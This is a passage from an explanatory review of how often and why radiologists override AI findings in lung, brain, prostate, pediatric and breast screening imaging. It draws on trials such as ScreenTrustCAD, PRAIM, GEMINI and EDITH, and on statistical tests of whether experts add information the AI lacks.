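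The researchers did not record a reason for each unchanged answer, but some radiologists told them that the AI gave different cancer predictions for nodules that looked alike. That complaint is about consistency, and more patient information would not resolve it.

To judge whether a lung nodule has grown, software must first match it to the same nodule on an earlier scan. *Artificial intelligence-based automated matching of pulmonary nodules on follow-up chest CT* (2025) tested a matching program on 153 follow-up examinations. A radiologist checked the results and recorded the cause of each error, such as a false detection. A study of overrides would need radiologists to make similar notes during their normal work.

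### Brain: what has treatment left behind?

Gliomas are tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells. Radiologists usually assess them with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), often after injecting a contrast agent that makes many tumours appear brighter, or "enhance". Treatment can make the scans harder to interpret. Surgery leaves a cavity, and *Deep Learning-Based Automated Post-Operative Gross Tumor Volume Segmentation in Glioblastoma Patients* (2024) lists swelling, bleeding and inflammation among the changes that make scans after surgery harder for software to analyse. Tissue damaged by radiotherapy can also enhance, sometimes months later. A radiologist who knows the dates of the operation and the radiotherapy can take these effects into account.

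Most research on this problem concerns segmentation, in which software outlines the tumour. Researchers score the outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the software's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

In *Postoperative glioblastoma segmentation*, Cepeda, Romero and colleagues (2024) ran several models on scans taken after surgery for glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumour. The table shows how well four of the models outlined leftover tumour on scans taken within 72 hours of surgery. Only 13 of the 36 patients in this group had any tumour left.

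| Model | Training material | Needs only two types of MRI image | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own model | 112 scans before surgery, 181 soon after, 102 at follow-up | No | 0.61 |
| HD-GLIO | 3,220 scans, 79 of them soon after surgery | No | 0.57 |
| Emory University | Scans of 225 patients, for use after surgery | Yes | 0.32 |
| DeepEOR | 1,053 scans before surgery, 72 after | Yes | 0.15 |

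Distribution shift may not fully explain DeepEOR's low score. DeepEOR was trained mainly on patients who had not yet had surgery, but HD-GLIO was trained on about as few scans taken soon after surgery and scored almost four times as high. HD-GLIO's training data did include series of scans taken over time, which may have helped.

A missing input could also explain part of the gap. On T1 images, a standard type of MRI, fresh blood looks bright both before and after the contrast injection, while the tumour looks bright only after it. The experts who drew the reference outlines compared the two images to tell blood from tumour. The Emory model and DeepEOR cannot do this because they do not receive the pre-injection image. Cepeda and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison. Their paper also gives two conflicting scores for DeepEOR on later scans,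 0.73 and 0.37, so it is unclear how much its performance recovers once the early bleeding has cleared.

Training on treated patients helps but does not remove the difficulty. A model trained on scans taken after surgery reached a Dice score of about 0.70 for leftover tumour in *Automatic and standardized surgical reporting for central nervous system tumors* (2025). *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention* (2026) cites a study of nearly 1,000 patients at 12 hospitals in which the best model reached 0.61. Human experts also agree poorly on tumour outlines immediately after surgery, according to Cepeda and colleagues, so some of the apparent error may lie in the reference outlines.

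Developers now design software to account for surgery. In *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2024), a public competition, entrants had to label the surgical cavity separately from the tumour. The system in *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (2026) chooses between models according to whether the patient has had treatment. These segmentation studies compare the software's output with expert outlines, but do not record overrides or disagreements over a patient's diagnosis.

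### Brain radiologists who saw the AI's answer

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, did show radiologists an AI's answer, though for a different task. Eleven consultants from London hospitals looked at brain MRIs taken without contrast and predicted whether a scan with contrast would show enhancing tumour. Each judged 100 cases alone, then again within the same week with the model's prediction in view.

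The radiologists' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on enhancing and non-enhancing cases, rose from 0.698 to 0.743 with the AI. The model alone scored 0.824. Half of each radiologist's cases enhanced, so these scores should roughly equal the share of correct answers. If the scores cover the same 1,100 readings, the radiologists gave about 90 fewer correct answers than the model, so in at least that many readings they saw a correct prediction and still gave the wrong answer.

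These would be real overrides, made in an experiment, but the researchers did not count them or ask the radiologists for their reasons. Missing context is unlikely to have caused them, because the radiologists and the model had the same three types of image and the paper's methods do not mention any clinical history. The model's confidence score would not have helped the radiologists spot errors, because it was 10 out of 10 for every wrong prediction.

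The radiologists' judgement still had some value. When Ruffle and colleagues used a fixed formula to combine it with the model's output, balanced accuracy rose to 0.841. In some published examples, the model had wrongly predicted enhancement and the radiologist's answer corrected the error.

### Prostate: blood tests, biopsies and treatment

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that doctors measure in the blood. Its level rises with cancer, but also with inflammation and harmless enlargement of the prostate, so doctors often divide the level by the prostate's volume. A PSA of 6 nanograms per millilitre gives a ratio of 0.20 in a 30-millilitre prostate and 0.075 in an 80-millilitre one. Many doctors regard a ratio above about 0.15 as a warning sign. Software can measure the prostate on an MRI, but it cannot calculate the ratio without the blood test result.

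Past biopsies and treatments matter too. Bleeding from a recent biopsy can leave patches that resemble cancer on some MRI images. Hormone treatment and radiotherapy shrink and darken the prostate, which makes a tumour harder to distinguish from surrounding tissue. A radiologist might therefore dismiss an AI flag at a recent biopsy site, or pursue a faint, unflagged spot in a treated man whose PSA is rising.

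These are reasons to expect overrides in both directions, but they don't show how often overrides happen. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) drew on interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, two of whom had used AI for prostate analysis. It examined how radiologists monitor AI tools in general, and interviews with two users cannot show how often radiologists reject AI findings on prostate MRI or why. Finding out would require records that link each rejected lesion to the patient's PSA, biopsy dates and treatment, and to the radiologist's stated reason.

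### Whole-body scans of children at high risk

Children with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare inherited condition, have a high risk of many kinds of cancer, so doctors monitor them with regular whole-body MRI scans. Earlier scans and past treatment matter when interpreting these images, as they do elsewhere. Age also matters, because a growing child's bone marrow can look bright without being diseased.

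*Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Moturu, 2026) tested software that colours possible tumours red. The software was trained and tested on data from 675 scans, only 27 of which contained tumours. On the final test set, it detected 6 of 7 tumours but also wrongly coloured roughly 0.5% to 2% of each scan. Tumours filled at most about 0.01% of a scan, so the falsely coloured area was at least 50 times as large as the tumours.

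Two radiologists each read 25 scans with the red overlay and then 25 different scans without it. They clicked on every spot they found suspicious:

| Spots marked | With AI overlay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 88 | 74 |
| Radiologist 2 | 22 | 59 |

Both took longer on average with the overlay. Their recommendations (no follow-up, follow-up or biopsy) matched in 11 of the 25 cases with the overlay and 10 without it.

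Moturu suggests that the overlay helped the second radiologist rule out false positives. The drop from 59 marks to 22 could also reflect automation bias, or the first 25 scans may have contained fewer suspicious spots, since the study did not randomly assign scans to the two conditions.

The radiologists must have passed over many of the red areas, so the study almost certainly contains real overrides. But we can't calculate an override rate from it, because it reports where the radiologists clicked, not which red areas they considered and rejected, or why. The description of the reading software mentions no earlier scans or medical records, so the radiologists may have had little more context than the AI.

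## How often do radiologists override AI, and what happens to those patients?

In three large screening studies that counted real overrides, radiologists rejected between half and nearly all of the AI flags they had not already agreed with. Most of the women whose flags were rejected had no further tests, so learning which of them had cancer takes years of follow-up, which none of the studies has published yet. The best evidence on outcomes comes from a British experiment with old mammograms.

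### Consensus decisions in ScreenTrustCAD

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) analysed the examinations of 54,991 women in this Swedish trial, which used AI as a third reader. Examinations flagged by the Lunit software or by either of the two radiologists went to the same consensus panel, which then recalled the woman or overrode the flag.

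| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

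The last column is the share recalled multiplied by the PPV. For AI-only flags, 4.6% times 22% gives about 1 cancer per 100 flagged examinations. The five groups add up to 5,489, the paper's total for the consensus discussion, although AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives 5,480. (The recalls add up to 1,353, five more than the paper's stated total.)

The panels overrode 1,800 of the 1,886 AI-only flags, or 95%. A flag from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as an AI-only flag, but recalls after an AI-only flag were more than six times as likely to find cancer.

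### Did the panels dismiss too many AI flags?

The gap in PPV suggests that the panels wanted stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged by AI than one flagged by a radiologist. If they had applied the same standard to both, one might expect roughly the same share of recalled women to have cancer, but the share was much higher after AI flags. Some women may therefore have gone home although the panel would have recalled them if a radiologist had raised the flag. The researchers, quoted by AuntMinnie, suggest that this may have led the trial to underestimate the benefit of AI.

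But a PPV is an average over the women recalled, and the doubtful decisions concern women the panels narrowly decided not to recall. Suppose the 86 recalled women had clear signs of cancer. If each of the other 1,800 had a 0.2% chance of cancer, the panels would have dismissed about 4 cancers and been right to recall so few. If the chance were 3%, they would have dismissed 54. The trial's recall rate and PPV would be the same in both cases.

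Another possible explanation for the low PPV after radiologists' flags is that the panels trusted their colleagues too much. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged and found 18 cancers among them. Recalling fewer of these women would narrow the gap in PPV, even if the panels recalled no more of the women whom the AI had flagged.

The signs on mammograms flagged only by AI may also have been less obvious to radiologists, as the researchers acknowledge. Two radiologists had already read each of those mammograms without flagging it. The difference in cancers per 100 flagged examinations is also uncertain, because it is based on 19 cancers in one group and 9 in the other. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.06.

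Some of the AI-only cancers that the panels acted on were serious. One was a 9 mm invasive tumour in a 55-year-old woman that had already spread to a lymph node. The number of cancers among the 1,800 dismissed flags remains unknown. To find out, the researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed, but that analysis has not yet appeared. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported "follow-up findings" from ScreenTrustCAD a few months before that paper appeared, but these covered the hospital's first year of routine AI use, after the software had replaced one of its two readers.

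### Alerts and "normal" tags in PRAIM

PRAIM, the German study of Vara MG, had 260,739 women in its AI group. Radiologists declined 52% of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. About 38% of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Recalls prompted by AI were also more likely to lead to a diagnosis in ScreenTrustCAD, and the same doubts about averages apply here.

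Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because the other reader worked independently and could still have sent some of those women to the consensus conference.

Radiologists do not seem to have dismissed the alerts quickly. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for those without a label, though the 99-second median also includes examinations where they accepted the alert.

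The study has not yet established what happened to the women whose alerts radiologists declined. Its minimum follow-up was 200 days from screening, which is long enough for the programme to document a diagnosis but too short to count most interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan an analysis after two to three years. They say that declining an alert may either prevent a needless recall or miss a chance to find cancer early. They also say these women could help measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Because nobody treated the flagged spots, later screening should show how many become diagnosed cancers.

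Radiologists found few cancers when they overrode the AI in the other direction. Among the women in the AI group who went to consensus despite a normal tag, 20 had cancer. The control group is a useful comparison because the software scored those examinations too, but the radiologists reported them without the AI viewer.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
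| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsied before any surgery | 82 | 86 |
| Cancer confirmed | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists sent almost the same share of these examinations to consensus in both groups, so most of the 8,032 referrals were probably disagreements that would have arisen even without the tag.

The AI group had 20 cancers among its normal-tagged examinations, but would have had about 36 at the control group's rate. Automation bias could explain the difference if some radiologists relied on the tag and overlooked tumours. But the AI group's recall rate was no lower, the study did not assign women to the groups at random, and the difference is close to what chance could produce.

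### Recorded reasons in Aberdeen

The override rates in ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM count rejections made for any reason, including an old scan, distrust of the software and a different opinion of the same image, so we can't tell from them how often radiologists overrode the AI because it lacked context.

The Scottish GEMINI study recorded radiologists' reasons for overriding AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes running the commercial system Mia alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen region. The readers decided without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three reviewers re-examined her mammogram with the AI's marks visible.

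This happened for 1,345 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. For the other 1,290 (96%), the reviewers overrode the AI, and the study lists their main reasons:

| Reason for not recalling | Share of the 1,290 |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| Benign features in the marked area | 30.2% |
| Calcified blood vessels | 7.0% |
| Scar or other change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
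| No lesion seen | 2.4% |
| Earlier assessment of the area found no cancer | 1.6% |

Radiologists cannot establish stability, past surgery or earlier assessments from the current mammogram alone. Together, these account for 58% of the overrides, or nearly 750 women. This is much more direct evidence for the role of context than the comparisons of separate readings at UCLA or in Norway. Earlier mammograms explained most of these overrides (about 690), while surgery explained about 34 and earlier assessments about 21.

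The reason a reviewer records for overriding the AI is not always the reason they did it. A reviewer who already thinks a spot is harmless may glance at the old scan, see no change and record that as the reason. Finding out which reason led to the override requires an experiment that varies what the reviewer knows.

The reviewers finished 848 of the 1,345 cases within 30 seconds. In those cases, they recalled 7 women and found 3 cancers. They recalled a larger share of women after longer reviews, presumably because they spent more time on harder cases.

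For four of the 11 extra cancers, arbiters in routine reading had decided against recall, but reviewers looked again after the AI flagged the case and reversed that decision. GEMINI does not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count the interval cancers among the 1,290 women whom the reviewers did not recall.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to conclude that German radiologists trust AI more than Swedish or Scottish ones. The three rates measure different things, though.

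| | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags counted | Flags that neither radiologist shared | Alerts shown after a reader saw nothing suspicious | Flags on women whom double reading had cleared |
| Number (share of women screened) | 1,886 (3.4%) | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Who could reject the flag | Consensus panel | The reader who saw the alert | Two or three reviewers |
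| Rejected | 95% | 52% | 96% |
| Cancers found per 100 flags counted | 1.0 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The threshold for flagging an examination probably explains much of the difference. In PRAIM, the AI flagged the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations. In GEMINI, Mia would have recalled 14.6% of the women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software first, but de Vries and colleagues report that time and governance constraints prevented this. Even if radiologists judged images the same way in both studies, they would reject a larger share of flags at the looser threshold, because more of those flags would be on less suspicious examinations.

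Cancer rates also differed between the studies. Screening found about 4 cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustCAD, 6 in PRAIM's AI group and 11 in GEMINI. If an AI system flagged 70% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy women, about 6% of its flags would be cancers at ScreenTrustCAD's rate and 13% at GEMINI's. The right override rate would therefore differ even with the same software and readers.

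The order of reading matters because it determines which flags are left to reject. In GEMINI, the two human readers had already recalled the women with the most obvious signs, so the reviewers mostly saw doubtful cases. In PRAIM, a single radiologist reconsidered a judgement made moments earlier. Some PRAIM radiologists also switched to their usual software for examinations not tagged as normal, so they never saw some alerts. Vara MG's score uses earlier mammograms when available, which may have prevented some false alarms about stable findings.

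The definition of an override and the choice of denominator can make the rates look far apart or identical. If an override in PRAIM means an alert that did not lead to a recall, the rate rises from 52% to 76%. If the ScreenTrustCAD denominator includes the AI flags that radiologists shared, the rate falls from 95% to 76%. The match is a coincidence, because the PRAIM figure leaves out examinations that the radiologist using the software had already found suspicious, while the ScreenTrustCAD figure includes them.

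### Cancers that readers overruled

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to women after an override. The London experiment used mammograms of 45,602 women from two screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with a Google AI system. Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of experienced readers made the final decision, with the AI's marks available. The readers did override the AI, but on old cases, so their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

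The table compares the final decisions with the results before arbitration, when a flag from either the first reader or the AI counted as a recall.

| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (44,879) | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Cancers found at the original screening, recalled (352) | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers recalled (136) | 32.4% | 8.8% |
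| Cancers found at the next screening round, recalled (235) | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, but it also cleared 117 women who had cancer or whose cancer came to light later. About 3% of the women it cleared had been diagnosed with cancer by the end of follow-up, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. These totals include women whom only the human reader had flagged.

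Arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had recalled. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 between rounds (interval cancers) and 52 at the next round. The overrides removed most of the AI's potential for earlier detection. After arbitration, 5.9% of interval cancers and 5.5% of next-round cancers were recalled with two human readers, not far below the 8.8% and 8.1% with AI.

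Not all 93 cases were clear mistakes by the arbitrators. Expert readers had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had pointed to the wrong place. Arbitrators who rejected these marks judged the spot correctly, although the woman had cancer elsewhere. In the other 48, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. Some of the cancers found in the next screening round may also have been too small to confirm at the time of arbitration.

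Context contributed to some of the errors. Earlier mammograms were available for 70 of the 93 women, and in 46 cases readers said these images changed their decision about recall. A slow-growing cancer can look unchanged between mammograms, which is sometimes falsely reassuring. But earlier images affected decisions in 60% of all arbitrated cases that had them, close to the 66% among the overruled cancers, so they don't appear to be especially misleading.

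Warren and colleagues also asked the arbitrators to rate the AI's assessments. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with 87% of those of the overruled cancers, compared with 48% across all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. The ratings show that they disagreed with the AI, but not whether the reason was a wrong mark, an old scan or a general distrust of the software.

### What the British EDITH trial will record

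A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), could provide follow-up data on overrides made in real care. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women are set to take part over three years, and recruitment has begun in Cambridge. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

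EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three ways of reading:

- Two human experts read each mammogram without AI.
- One human expert reads first, and the AI acts as the second reader.
- The AI reads first and sorts the mammograms by risk. One expert reads the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, all knowing the AI's result.

A third expert or a panel arbitrates disagreements about recall. When the AI reads first, a mammogram it scores very high also goes to arbitration automatically, even if no reader finds it suspicious. Each centre uses one randomly allocated AI product. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, said that her team had tested four systems and that NHS staff would make all clinical decisions.

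The registered outcomes include the arbitration rate, the share of all screened women who need a third person's reading. It differs from an override rate because it also counts disagreements that end in a recall, and it is calculated over all screened women, including those the AI never flagged. It also depends on local rules. In the London experiment, using AI as the second reader increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall.

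The researchers would have to link each AI result to the final decision on the same woman to calculate an override rate. They also plan to study how readers' behaviour varies with the AI product, its threshold, the reader's experience and the time spent on the task. The registered outcomes do not include the reasons for arbitration decisions. If the final data set lacks those reasons, EDITH could show how often cancer followed a dismissed AI flag, but not whether the arbitrators had relied on an earlier scan.

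Readers will also have a period to get used to the software. When a centre first joins, two experts may read mammograms in the standard way while also considering the AI's result, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). Overrides from this period may differ from later ones, as readers learn which marks deserve attention.

The trial is due to enrol women until November 2028 and to publish its main analysis before interval cancers have been counted. The final analysis will wait until all the women have had a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. The last women to join will reach three years in late 2031.

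## How can an override based on context be told apart from distrust or error?

Reviewers in the Aberdeen study attributed 58% of their overrides to an earlier scan, past surgery or an earlier assessment, but a stated reason may not be the real one. Researchers can narrow down the cause by checking whether radiologists' decisions predict who has cancer, or by changing what radiologists know and seeing whether their decisions change.

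### Five rival explanations

| Why the radiologist rejects the classification | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Extra information | Overrides cluster in patients with earlier scans, operations or symptoms, and change when the radiologist cannot see those facts |
| Better reading of the same image | Overrides continue without those facts, and other radiologists who see only the image agree |
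| General distrust of AI | The radiologist rejects strong and weak flags alike, but accepts more of them if they seem to come from a colleague |
| Fear of liability | The radiologist overrides negative results more readily than positive ones |
| Plain error | The same radiologist decides differently on a second reading |

A radiologist who has extra information or reads the image better has knowledge the AI lacks. This can also be true of a radiologist who distrusts the AI, because someone who ignores the software altogether may still read mammograms well.

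Fear of liability is a poor explanation for most rejected flags. A missed cancer presumably carries a greater legal risk than an unnecessary recall, so a radiologist worried about liability would hesitate to dismiss a flag. Yet the ScreenTrustCAD panels dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised.

Several causes can also combine in one decision. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical woman with a known benign cyst. The radiologist sees a similar mass in the same place, assumes it is the cyst and overlooks that it has grown and developed irregular edges. If an AI had flagged that mass, the radiologist would have wrongly overridden the AI because of context.

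Surveys show some disappointment with AI but don't link it to particular decisions. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a 2026 survey of 215 breast radiologists. Of those who used AI, 34.7% reported fewer recalls, while 59.3% of non-users expected fewer. Respondents also named doubts about accuracy and reliability as a barrier to adopting AI. Such doubts could make a radiologist discount flags in general, or only those that look wrong.

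A later scan can provide a further clue. If a radiologist rejects a flag because a scar is old, an AI without the patient's history should flag the same scar again next time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) looked at follow-up scans in a study of AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. After a radiologist rejected an AI flag, the same disagreement never recurred. In 65.4% of these cases, both then found no clot, and in 30.8% both found one. Clots can form or dissolve between scans, so these figures don't show who was right the first time. The approach would suit scars and old calcifications better because they change slowly.

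### A test of whether the radiologist adds anything

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. If the expert's judgement (Ŷ) adds nothing to the algorithm's inputs (X), then the true outcome (Y) is independent of Ŷ given X. This means that among patients with identical inputs, knowing the expert's decision does not help predict who is ill.

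Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the algorithm's would not show whether an override was based on context. A doctor may know an important fact that the algorithm lacks but combine it poorly with the other evidence, and so make more mistakes than an algorithm that uses the data it has precisely. The doctor's decisions would still contain information unavailable to the algorithm.

The test has five steps:

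1. Pair up patients whose inputs X are identical or nearly so.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Calculate the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the original, breaking ties at random.

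That share is, in effect, the p-value. If the expert adds nothing, swapping the decisions for two matched patients should not systematically change the number of errors. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert must have distinguished between patients whose inputs to the algorithm matched.

This invented example has five pairs of women. The AI gave both women in each pair the same score, so X is that score.

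| Pair | AI score | First woman | Second woman | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Recall, cancer | No recall, healthy | Two more errors |
| 2 | 45 | Recall, cancer | No recall, healthy | Two more errors |
| 3 | 30 | Recall, healthy | No recall, healthy | None |
| 4 | 25 | Recall, healthy | No recall, cancer | Two fewer errors |
| 5 | 10 | No recall, healthy | No recall, healthy | None |

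The radiologist made three errors, one in pair 3 and two in pair 4. Only pairs 1, 2 and 4 can change the total, which gives eight equally likely combinations of swaps. One gives fewer than three errors, three give exactly three, and four give more. Counting each tie as half gives a p-value of 2.5/8, or about 0.31, so the radiologist could easily have done this well by chance. Even if the radiologist had made no errors in pair 4, the p-value would have been 0.06. The test therefore needs many pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ.

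Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract to test whether doctors' admission decisions contained information beyond the nine inputs of a standard risk score. They compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p<0.001). Yet the doctors' decisions matched the patients' later needs only 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the best simple cutoff on the score. The doctors admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission, but their decisions still contained useful information missing from the score.

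### Limits of the test

The test needs reliable outcomes, so verification bias can distort it. Suppose a radiologist recalls only one of two women who have the same AI score and the same small tumour. As long as the records count the other woman as healthy, swapping the two decisions would seem to add errors, even though the radiologist had no insight. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle decisions that affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advising, includes the same warning.

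Close matches are also hard to find among images, because two mammograms cannot match on millions of pixels the way two patients can match on nine numbers. Small mismatches add up. If the patients in a pair differ slightly, the chance that the decisions fell as they did, rather than swapped between the two patients, might be 50.1% instead of 50%. By Alur and colleagues' formula, deviations of that size across 100 pairs could raise the false positive rate by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

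The method allows matching women on the AI's score, as in the example, which avoids this difficulty. But the test then shows only that the radiologist adds information beyond the score. That information could come from an old scan or from a detail in the current image that the AI misjudged. So the version of the test that is practical for mammograms cannot distinguish the use of context from a better reading of the same image.

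The test also cannot identify which fact an expert used. In the emergency study, doctors may have considered blood-thinning medication, which the risk score ignores, but the result would be the same if they had relied on something else. Because the test assesses a set of decisions together, it cannot classify a single override. Running it only on women whom the AI had flagged would at least show whether the decisions to reject flags contained useful information.

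### Measuring how much each side adds

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much a radiologist's knowledge is worth, which a p-value does not show. The measure uses an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how each piece of information relates to the outcome. The value that a radiologist adds to an AI is the best score this decision-maker could expect with both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's decision, minus the best score it could expect with the AI's prediction alone.

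Suppose 100 women all have an AI prediction of 20%, and 20 of them have cancer. The score for each woman is 1 minus the squared error of the estimate. With only the AI's prediction, the best estimate for everyone is 20%, which gives an average score of 0.84. Suppose the radiologist then recalls 50 of the women, of whom 18 have cancer, and clears the other 50, of whom 2 have cancer. The ideal decision-maker would estimate 36% for the recalled women and 4% for the others, and the average score would rise to about 0.866. The radiologist's decisions therefore add about 0.026 to the average score. If the radiologist had recalled women at random, the decisions would add nothing.

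Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using five AI models and radiologists' written reports. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa. The outcome was the result of two blood tests for heart problems, which has little to do with tumours. The researchers also did not separate what the radiologists saw in the image from what they knew about the patient.

They also tested whether the measure predicts how much an AI helps people. In an online experiment, 421 participants estimated house prices with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two facts that the participants could not interpret. That model reduced the participants' average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. The difference is small, but it supports the idea that a model with different information is more useful than an equally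 accurate one that uses only what people already know.

Imaging software and the radiologist work from the same image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI adds little if it mainly summarises an image the expert has already studied. A model can become more accurate without becoming more helpful if it improves only at spotting what the radiologist would have noticed anyway.

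### An experiment that varied history and AI separately

An experiment can isolate the effect of extra information by giving it to radiologists for some cases and withholding it for others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford. The radiologists read the X-rays under four conditions: alone, with AI predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding.

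Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then with it. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present.

The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Neither is specific to tumours, although a cloudy area can be a sign of cancer. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

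| | Effect of clinical history | Effect of AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the expert standard | 4.0% smaller | No significant change |
| Distance from the AI's estimate | No significant change | 18.3% smaller |

The history made radiologists slightly more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The benefit may look larger than it was, because the five experts who set the standard had also read the history.

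On average, the history did not move radiologists away from the AI. If missing context caused most of their disagreements with the AI, one would expect the history to widen the gap between them. It may have done so for some patients and narrowed the gap for others. None of the patients in the experiment had an earlier X-ray, which was the kind of context that mattered most in Aberdeen.

### Why good advice did not help

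The AI in this experiment was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, but fell when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

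log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner would give full weight both to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own (d = 1). In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI.

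Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 6. The correct answer is then 60%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at about 32%. If the cutoff for further tests were 50%, this radiologist would override the AI without having any extra information at all. (The 20%, the factor of 6 and the cutoff are illustrative.)

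The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its prediction was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. On its own, that is a reason for more concern, but it should reassure a radiologist who has already noticed a shadow and expected a much higher figure. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

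Open distrust does not seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI little weight. Before starting, they saw figures on its performance and 50 worked examples, and only 16% later said they thought it was inaccurate. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of effort was not the cause either.

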